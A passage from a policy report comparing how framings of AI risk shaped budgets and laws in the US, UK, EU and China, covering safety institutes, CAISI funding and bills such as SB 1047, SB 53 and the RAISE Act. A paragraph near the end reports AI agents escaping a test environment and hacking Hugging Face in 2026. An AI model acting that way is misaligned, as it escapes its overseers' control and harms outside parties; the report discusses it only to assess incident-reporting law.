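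That recommendation specifies an agency but no funding amount or date. The government's target for computing power is more specific. SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) reports that ministers agreed to expand the state's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The plan would also fund regulators to build AI expertise and require all of them to report each year on how they had enabled innovation and growth. This reporting requirement would put mild pressure on regulators to encourage AI adoption. The law firm BCLP noted that the government's response did not clarify what AI regulation it intended to introduce.

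The European Union's *AI Continent Action Plan* of 2025 also puts growth first. Faveri and Bhasin, who coded it as the EU's regional strategy, found that the European Commission stressed AI leadership and capacity building. The Commission mentioned human rights and national security as goals less often than member states did, but paid more attention than most of them to diversity and inclusion. One likely reason for the light treatment of rights is that the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could leave discrimination and similar risks to that law.

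Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, traced how themes changed across eight other EU documents from 2019 to 2025. They used software to group each document's sentences by topic, then labelled the groups themselves. Before the AI Act, the main themes were ethics, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. From the Act onward, they were enforcement, documentation and risk assessment, so at least some early concerns came to be covered by law. Attention to AI's environmental effects and to the future of work declined. The shift partly reflects the choice of documents, because the early ones were advice from an expert group, while the later ones were the Act and official guidance on complying with it. Guidance on prohibited practices, for example, has little reason to discuss unemployment.

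China published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017 and has issued newer plans since. An opinion article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats the 2017 plan as the foundation of Chinese policy and quotes its aim of serving "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The article contrasts this sense of mission with Western governments' habit of presenting AI as a threat. It argues that framing AI as a mission lets Beijing give clear direction through central institutions, such as the National Data Administration created in 2023, while framing it as a risk scatters authority among regulators and leaves hospitals and schools unsure what they may do.

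The evidence for that effect is slight, consisting mainly of conversations with 25 professionals in three countries. The contrast also depends on comparing different kinds of documents, with a law (the EU's AI Act) and a 2022 American statement of rights on the Western side and a development strategy on the Chinese side. The Chinese strategy looks much more like the American plan of 2025, because both describe AI as a national effort to gain economic and military strength. The Chinese strategy also addresses risk. It set a 2025 deadline for the country's first AI laws, ethical norms and means of assessing AI's safety, whereas the risk measures in the American plan have no such deadline.

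## Where the money went: public spending under each framing

The 2025 American AI plan gave agencies new tasks, but most of those tasks need money that only Congress can provide. Spending is therefore a more demanding test of a framing's influence than a strategy is, as long as requests, authorizations and appropriations are counted separately.

The amounts requested, authorized and appropriated for a programme can differ widely, as they do for CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the administration's request for 2027 at $28.0 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill authorizing $20 million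 a year, after its sponsor proposed $100 million and then withdrew the proposal. The centre could spend only the appropriated money. Congress was still negotiating the 2027 budget in late 2026, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### What each programme received

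The table uses the latest appropriation where possible. The defence figure is a request, because the enacted defence budget spreads AI across many programmes without giving a total. It combines three items in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense: $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a classified effort called AI-enabled deterrence, and $0.5 billion for projects to speed up military use of AI. The British institute's budget comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), and the larger British research figure comes from the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

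| Programme | Year | Sum | Stated purpose | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence AI | 2027 | $48.9 billion, requested | Military computing power and AI tools | Security (race) |
| CHIPS Act | 2022, over five years | $52.7 billion, appropriated | Chip factories and research in the United States | Security (race) and innovation |
| US export control bureau | 2026 | $235 million, appropriated | Keeping sensitive technology from adversaries | Security (both strands) |
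| CAISI | 2026 | Up to $10 million, appropriated | AI research, standards and testing | Security and innovation |
| US National Science Foundation grants for safe AI | 2023 | $20 million, offered | Research on safe learning systems | Catastrophic and near-term harm |
| UK research funding for AI | 2026 to 2030 | £1.6 billion, committed | Research and its use across the economy | Innovation |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million, allocated | Testing advanced models, research on their risks | Security and catastrophic |
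| EU AI Office | 2024 | About €46 million at launch | Supervising general-purpose models | Catastrophic and near-term harm |
| US agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 2026 | $1.212 billion, appropriated | Enforcing discrimination law, and much else | Partly near-term harm |
| UK work on AI and jobs | From 2026 | £10 million a year, announced | Understanding how AI will change work | Near-term harm |

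The largest sums are associated with race and innovation framing, but not all of that money is for AI. For example, Congress passed the CHIPS Act a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its supporters cited a shortage of chips for cars, dependence on factories in Taiwan, and competition with China. The factories it subsidizes make chips for many products.

Spending on AI safety is harder to identify in public accounts. The National Science Foundation has no separate appropriation for it, and Open Philanthropy, a private funder worried about catastrophic risk, funded part of the foundation's 2023 safety grant programme. The EU AI Office started with money from existing EU programmes, and it supervises models under a law that covers both discrimination and large-scale accidents.

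A programme's stated purpose may not be the reason politicians voted for it. The 2026 law that funded CAISI also gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion. Federal Budget IQ quotes the Senate appropriations chair as saying the law would advance "the technology-based economy", and the House appropriations chair as saying it would help to counter China's investments in research. One chair used innovation framing and the other used race framing to defend the same money, so the budget can't show which argument won the votes.

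Export controls are better evidence that race framing affects spending, because they are hard to justify without a rival. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes the bureau's $235 million as a way to keep sensitive technologies from "foreign adversaries". That sum was a 25 per cent increase, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for it. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes a further rise to $414.2 million. However, the advocacy group cites reports that smugglers were getting controlled chips into China because the bureau was short of money. Evidence that the programme was failing could have persuaded Congress to increase its funding under any framing.

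Innovation framing doesn't guarantee money either. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a March 2026 hearing that focused on AI's benefits. One witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling funding for AI research.

### CAISI compared with defence AI

For 2027, the administration requested $48.9 billion for defence AI and $28.0 million for CAISI, or about $1,750 for defence AI for every dollar for CAISI. These figures give the fairest comparison because both are requests.

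The ratio depends heavily on what counts as defence AI. The Department of War's overview lists its three AI items alongside $53.6 billion for drones, and adding the drones raises the ratio to about 3,660 to 1. MeriTalk reports a different total, $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined, which gives about 2,090 to 1. Counting only the $0.5 billion for projects gives 18 to 1.

These labels also overlap. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems and more than $20 billion for cyber capabilities. Some of the AI projects support cyber operations, so adding the categories together could count some money twice.

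Most of the gap comes from the price of hardware. The $46.0 billion is for chips, data centres and related equipment, while CAISI mainly needs skilled staff and access to models that companies have already built. Hiring 50 more researchers might cost about $15 million a year, which would be a major increase for CAISI but a tiny fraction of the defence budget. A government that cared equally about testing AI and using it in war would still spend far more on using it in war.

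Defence AI makes up 3.4 per cent of the department's $1,450 billion request, and CAISI makes up 3.3 per cent of the $854 million request for its parent agency, NIST. By that measure, the two get almost the same priority. If framing AI as a security matter brings in more money, one reason could be that the issue then goes to a department with a much larger budget.

But small agencies can receive large sums. NIST (2025) lists the CHIPS research programme as one of its offices, and the CHIPS Act provided $11 billion for research and development. NIST's modest size alone therefore does not explain why CAISI has received so little.

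The defence request may also go unfunded. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department asked for mandatory funds for AI, which come from a separate law rather than the annual appropriations. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that one part of the request, $4.2 billion for buying infrastructure, depends entirely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The programme received no money in 2025 or 2026.

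### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in 2023 and removed "Safety" from the institute's name in 2025. These are the closest available cases of a framing changing while an organization stays in place, which makes them useful for checking whether money, staff and research changed too.

The British institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The framing was mostly about innovation, because the government wanted Britain to build its own capability and adopt the technology safely.

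Talk of extreme risk grew over the following months. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI". By September the organization was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused on the risks of the most capable models.

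Rishi Sunak held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and Sunak turned the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

The government announced the £100 million before most of this talk. The open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March, so ministers had heard warnings, but they didn't present the money mainly as a response to catastrophic risk. Catastrophic framing more plausibly affected how the money was spent than whether it was committed. A taskforce that might have helped to build British models became an organization that tested models built by others.

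In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The political context had changed as well as the name, since Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in government and the new Trump administration was openly hostile to talk of AI safety.

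The budget didn't rise immediately after the name change. DSIT's plans, published eight months later, show £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. That is a cut of 9 per cent before inflation, although DSIT said the later funding was meant to "maintain current operations".

According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, the institute had also grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Much of its scientific leadership came from AI safety. The institute names Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Yoshua Bengio as a member of its advisory board. It also had closer links with the security services. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security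 Institute*.

The institute's research agenda changed less than its name. Shortly after the renaming, it opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* presents the fund as support for areas critical to national security, while DIGIT describes it as covering "AI security and safety". In July 2025 the institute also announced a £15 million project on alignment, which is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. That project directly addresses loss of control, so officials could evidently continue such work under the new framing.

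In October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). HM Treasury didn't specify the period over which the money would be spent. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

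The UK government's announcement of AI security funding combined security and innovation framings. HM Treasury argued that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The package included £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence, £70 million for a centre to find software flaws, and £165 million for biosecurity. Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, put the total at about £600 million.

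Security framing may have helped the institute get this money, but the institute had already had its new name for 20 months. Recent events fit the timing better. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had increased pressure on governments to act. On Kingdon's account, the incidents opened a policy window and the institute was an existing solution. It might have received the money even under its old name.

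### The American institute changes its name

The US Department of Commerce created its AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the Biden administration intended its model testing to mirror the work of institutes in Britain and the EU. In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he wanted the centre to help industry. But he also told it to study cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign AI, so much of the work on dangerous capabilities stayed. CAISI continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements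 with developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Congress barely reacted to the new name. It appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, the same limit as in 2024. Members who wanted more money had begun to frame AI as a race. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that fully funding NIST's AI work was "critically important to maintaining the United States' edge".

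The administration's request for 2027 looks more like an effect of framing. According to Gates and Szakal, it would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The stated reasons for the increase are to spread American AI, achieve "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analyse Chinese models. The Trump administration probably would not have requested a 155 per cent increase for a body called the AI Safety Institute.

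The timing also makes it less likely that the increase was a reaction to Anthropic restricting access to Mythos in April 2026. Departments prepare their budget requests many months in advance, so officials had probably decided on most of the increase before then. But they may have thought that CAISI needed more staff to carry out the tasks in the 2025 AI plan. In that case, a new response would explain the money, rather than a new framing of the danger.

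Members of Congress agreed more easily that CAISI should exist than on how much to spend on it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient". The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also wanted more but worried that the wrong figure could "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew his proposal for $100 million, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

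Money and a secure name don't guarantee that an agency can do its job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the centre's director left in July 2026 after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

A more dramatic renaming followed in November, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on the president's orders (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). ControlAI uses almost the same term, "superintelligence", for something it wants governments to ban. It is too early to look for an effect on spending, and outsiders may struggle to find one. Experts were already urging the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as its predecessor had done.

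### Whether programmes for present harms lost money

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't make people worry less about present harms. Budgets can be used to test whether the distraction hypothesis holds for institutions. If it does, programmes that address present harms should have lost money or grown more slowly when governments began to fund institutes for catastrophic risk.

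In the United States, the same annual appropriations bill funds both NIST and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, including discrimination by hiring software. Congress gave the EEOC $455 million in 2023, before NIST's AI Safety Institute existed, and the same amount in 2024, when the institute got its first appropriation. Inflation reduced what the money could buy, but Congress did not cut the EEOC's budget to offset the new spending.

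Later figures cover a wider group of agencies that includes the EEOC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), Congress gave the group $1.212 billion in 2026, down $25 million, or 2 per cent, from about $1.237 billion the year before. CAISI's funding doesn't explain the fall, because its limit stayed at $10 million, and even closing CAISI and giving the group all of its money would not have made up the difference.

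The president had requested a much larger cut to the group's funding, of 43 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Most of this came from a plan to close the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal help for people on low incomes, so the figure doesn't measure hostility to discrimination enforcement in particular. The request is also poor evidence that catastrophic risk distracted the government from discrimination, because the same administration removed "safety" from the institute's name.

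An agency can keep its budget and still do less about AI's present harms. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, in which a practice unintentionally disadvantages one group. Victims of biased hiring software often have to rely on such claims because they can rarely prove intent. The order was part of a wider campaign against diversity policies and had nothing to do with extinction risk.

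Some evidence favours the distraction hypothesis. When Kyle renamed the British institute, he excluded bias from its work while research on loss of control continued. The 2026 British package gave the institute £120 million and offered only £10 million a year to study AI and jobs. But Kyle also added fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too, to the institute's priorities. And the 2026 package increased funding for both kinds of risk, though by very different amounts.

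When the US House Science Committee was deciding what CAISI should do, it adopted an amendment for the center to track how far AI can carry out AI research by itself, a common concern among people who fear loss of control. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, proposed adding assessments of child safety but withdrew the proposal. Members often withdraw amendments in return for a promise of later talks, as Obernolte did with his $100 million, so her withdrawal is only weak evidence that the committee gave less weight to a present harm.

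The clearest possible trade-off is inside NIST. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in 2026, with up to $10 million of that for CAISI. The rest supports other work on measuring AI, which can include research on bias. If Congress kept the total at $55 million and gave CAISI $28 million, funding for that other work would fall from $45 million to $27 million. The administration's request avoids this by adding the full $17 million to NIST's AI budget, but it cuts the laboratories' overall funding, and researchers in fields unrelated to AI would bear most of those cuts.

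## Laws compared: which bills passed, were weakened or failed

A legislature can regulate AI without spending much because companies bear most of the cost of complying, which gives them a strong reason to oppose the law. A framing that helps an agency win funding may therefore not be enough to pass a bill that imposes costly duties on companies, even if legislators agree about the danger.

The table compares eight measures, classified by the framing in their opening findings or in their sponsors' arguments. Times run from introduction to signature unless otherwise noted.

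| Measure | Framing | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Time to pass | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, yearly audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Under 7 months to reach the governor | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
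| California SB 53 | Catastrophic | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million | Under 9 months | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | About 9 months | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Near-term harm | People who post intimate images without consent, and platforms | Platforms remove images within 48 hours of a request | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor | 4 months, on its second attempt | In force |
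| Colorado AI Act | Near-term harm | Developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments | $20,000 per violation | About 5 weeks | Legislature replaced it before it took effect |
| California SB 243 | Near-term harm | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users it is AI, respond to talk of suicide, protect minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Under 9 months | In force |
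| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Near-term harm | Providers and users of AI in hiring, credit, policing and other areas | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover | About 3 years | Lawmakers agreed to postpone them |
| US chip export controls | Security | Exporters of advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Obtain a licence | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | No vote needed | In force, with repeated changes |

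### Two bills from one senator

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Because the bills had the same sponsor, governor and subject, comparing them gives unusually good evidence about what other factors led to the different outcomes.

SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which became law, describe nearly the same risks. The text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), states that AI without proper human control could help people create weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber weapons. The findings of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", naming loss of control more directly than SB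 1047 did.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way of shutting a model down in place before they began training it. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

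SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company could therefore largely comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

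The penalties differ even more. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue at which its main duties apply to a company.

The California Legislature's analysis lists 13 late changes that Wiener made to SB 53, most of which weakened it. The changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The bill framed AI risk as catastrophic throughout, so a change in framing can't explain why its requirements became weaker.

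Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, which thezvi quotes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones in the bill, or more so. thezvi doubted this explanation because a bill that covered more companies would have been harder to sign. Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 supports that doubt, since that bill kept the same threshold for computing power and limited its main duties to companies with high revenues.

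A bill's strictness therefore looks more important than its diagnosis of the risk, though other things also changed that year. Newsom had appointed a group of experts to advise him, which gave him an obvious reason to sign a bill based on their advice. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the group mostly recommended the policies he had just vetoed, but without any serious discussion of legal liability. Anthropic backed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Companies had also lobbied hard over SB 1047. Two decisions by one governor aren't enough to determine how much each of these factors mattered.

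These outcomes also don't show that legislators reject strict duties under catastrophic framing. Both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 48 votes for the bill in the 80-member Assembly.

Wiener did change how he framed the response to AI risk. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, he presented SB 53 as a way to "trust, but verify". Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalize what many frontier developers already did. But the bill's duties became milder along with the language, so nobody can say whether Newsom would have signed a strict bill that Wiener had described as transparency.

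### How much stringency a governor will accept

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text close to SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that state bills on frontier models were moving from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

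Illinois then went further by enacting SB 315 in mid-2026. The law adds independent audits but is otherwise much like California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years earlier than those Wiener had given up. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. All three states aimed their laws at catastrophic risk, so governors seem to have become willing to sign stricter bills while the framing stayed much the same.

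In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said this fell below the threshold for a mandatory report under SB 53, California's compromise law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents in which someone is hurt or catastrophic harm occurs. One of its late amendments had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the hack might well have met that test.

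Newsom has since moved toward the policies he vetoed. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent organizations to evaluate AI systems, although no developer has to use one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The same month Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options for compulsory verification, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He had already heard the argument about catastrophic risk during both earlier debates, but the hacks were new. This suggests that the hacks acted as focusing events and made old solutions attractive again.

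### Narrow and broad laws against present harm

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act alongside teenagers whose classmates had used AI to make naked pictures of them. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Since May 2026, platforms have had to meet the act's 48-hour deadline for removing such images.

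Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also addressed harm to living people, but it was far broader, covering AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job or a loan. It imposed a duty of care on the companies that build and use these systems and gave consumers a right to an explanation (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025, *How different states are approaching AI*). The legislature passed the act in about a month, then backed away from it over the next two years.

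Colorado legislators first postponed the start of the state's AI act from February to June 2026. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a law on notice and disclosure. Engine, which lobbies for startups, attributes the change to sustained legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice joined and a court order that paused enforcement.

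In the same session, Colorado restricted the use of AI in mental health therapy and required a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends that a health insurer deny coverage. Its legislators still seemed willing to protect people from AI in specific industries. Other states did much the same. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, but also counts at least six new laws on health insurers' use of AI.

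The European Union's high-risk rules resemble the Colorado act and faced similar problems. They cover AI in hiring, credit, education, policing and other areas, and most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the wider package in spring 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The Commission argued partly that the technical standards companies needed were late. A delay for that reason leaves job applicants without the protection for longer, but it doesn't mean that governments stopped believing in the harm.

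Narrow laws probably lasted better for several reasons. Hardly anyone defends fake nude images of schoolgirls, but people disagree about when unequal hiring rates count as discrimination, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. A law on intimate images mainly burdens platforms, which already remove other illegal material. Colorado's act would have burdened employers, banks, landlords and software firms, which gave them all a reason to resist it. Broad laws also take longer to prepare for, so legislators set later start dates, and opponents can use the wait to press for changes.

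Even narrow laws can be struck down, however. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on election deepfakes, although they addressed a specific harm to identifiable candidates. Most of the surviving laws are very new, and opposition could grow as states extend liability from the people who make deepfakes to the companies whose tools they use.

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, help separate the effect of a sympathetic victim from the effect of a mild duty. On the same day in October 2025, Newsom signed one bill meant to protect children from chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed another, the LEAD for Kids Act. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Newsom feared that this would amount to a ban for minors. As with Wiener's two bills, he accepted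 the bills' account of the problem but chose the less strict law.

Tennessee's 2026 chatbot law is a counterexample. According to Engine, it makes knowingly training AI to provide emotional support a serious felony and lets courts order companies to shut down or retrain a model. If that description is right, a conservative state has accepted a form of shutdown power that California's governor refused. Tennessee has far fewer AI developers than California, so political support for a strict law may depend heavily on where the affected companies are.

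### Passage rates by topic

Comparisons of famous bills leave out the hundreds that failed with little notice. Two organizations counted state AI bills in 2025 and published the number signed into law on each topic. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) covers 1,080 bills, and Dawson and colleagues used a Brookings list of 260.

| Topic | Larger count (1,080 bills) | Smaller count (260 bills, to 27 June) |
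|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, or sexual images made without consent | 68 of 301 (23%) | 0 of 53 |
| Elections | Not given separately | 0 of 33 |
| Government use of AI | 13 of 64 (20%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Health care | 9 of 83 (11%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Employment | Not given | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| High-risk AI and automated decisions | Not given | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Transparency for generative AI | Not given | 2 of 31 (6%) |

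The counts differ widely on deepfakes, the topic that matters most for the argument about identifiable victims. Dawson and colleagues stopped counting in June, when some bills were still pending, and they note that trackers define AI bills differently. The smaller list may also have missed deepfake bills that amended an existing criminal law.

If the larger count is right, deepfake bills became law at a much higher rate than the rest. MultiState reports that governors signed fewer than 11 per cent of all the bills, or at most 118. Of these, 68 were on deepfakes, so governors signed at most 50 of the other 779 bills, or about 6 per cent. In the smaller count, only two of the 29 bills on high-risk AI had become law, which offers some support for the idea that broad rules are harder to pass.

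A later study by the same Brookings team, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern when it sorted 386 bills from 2025 into three themes. Responsible governance bills had the highest passage rate, at 38.6 per cent (44 of 114), followed by transparency and trust at 15.5 per cent, and protection of the individual had the lowest. Near-term harm framing suits the last theme best, so sympathetic victims were not enough to get bills passed. The team suspects that governance bills passed easily because they mostly build institutions and meet little ideological resistance. It also linked failure to pass bills with features of a state that no framing would change, such as a workforce with little technical education.

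Stringency also seems to affect which bills pass. Many of the laws that do pass require little of private companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 19 per cent of the year's new state laws contained no mandates and another 14 per cent applied only to the public sector. Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* found specific rules for AI developers or deployers in only 33 of 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025.

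None of these studies coded how sponsors framed their bills. Topic is only a rough substitute for framing, because bills on different topics also differ in cost and in who opposes them. *AI Watermarking* (2026) partly avoids this problem by examining 43 measures on a single subject, the labelling of AI-generated content. Even on this one topic, the legislature made a large difference. Seven measures became law (six from the states and the EU AI Act), but none of the ten federal bills did.

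### Export controls and the race with China

Security framing produced some of the strictest rules on AI hardware without a new law. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce used powers from a 2018 law to require licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Officials drew on the threat strand of this framing when they warned that the Chinese military would use the chips. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had drawn on the race strand a few weeks earlier when he said that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

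The Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules in 2023, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, dropped the Biden rule in May, and that summer allowed H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. Supporters of looser controls argued that China should depend on American chips rather than develop its own, so race framing provided a case for both tightening and loosening the rules.

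Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that talk of an AI race serves to justify deregulation. He says it discourages strict rules at home and reduces international initiatives to empty statements of principle. He criticizes the reasoning that reaching the most advanced AI before a rival matters most for national security, that safety rules at home take time, and that a country should therefore accept some danger now because the winner can write the rules later. If both countries reason this way, each removes its own safeguards and both become less safe.

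Abiri's evidence includes Cruz's advice to "outrace" China rather than burden developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. China's final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. Abiri also argues that a lead would be too brief to justify lasting risks, because the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

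These examples show that companies and politicians used the argument, but not how often it determined the outcome. China's final rules kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri calls the Chinese evidence circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private. California, New York and Illinois also passed their frontier laws while the argument was at its height.

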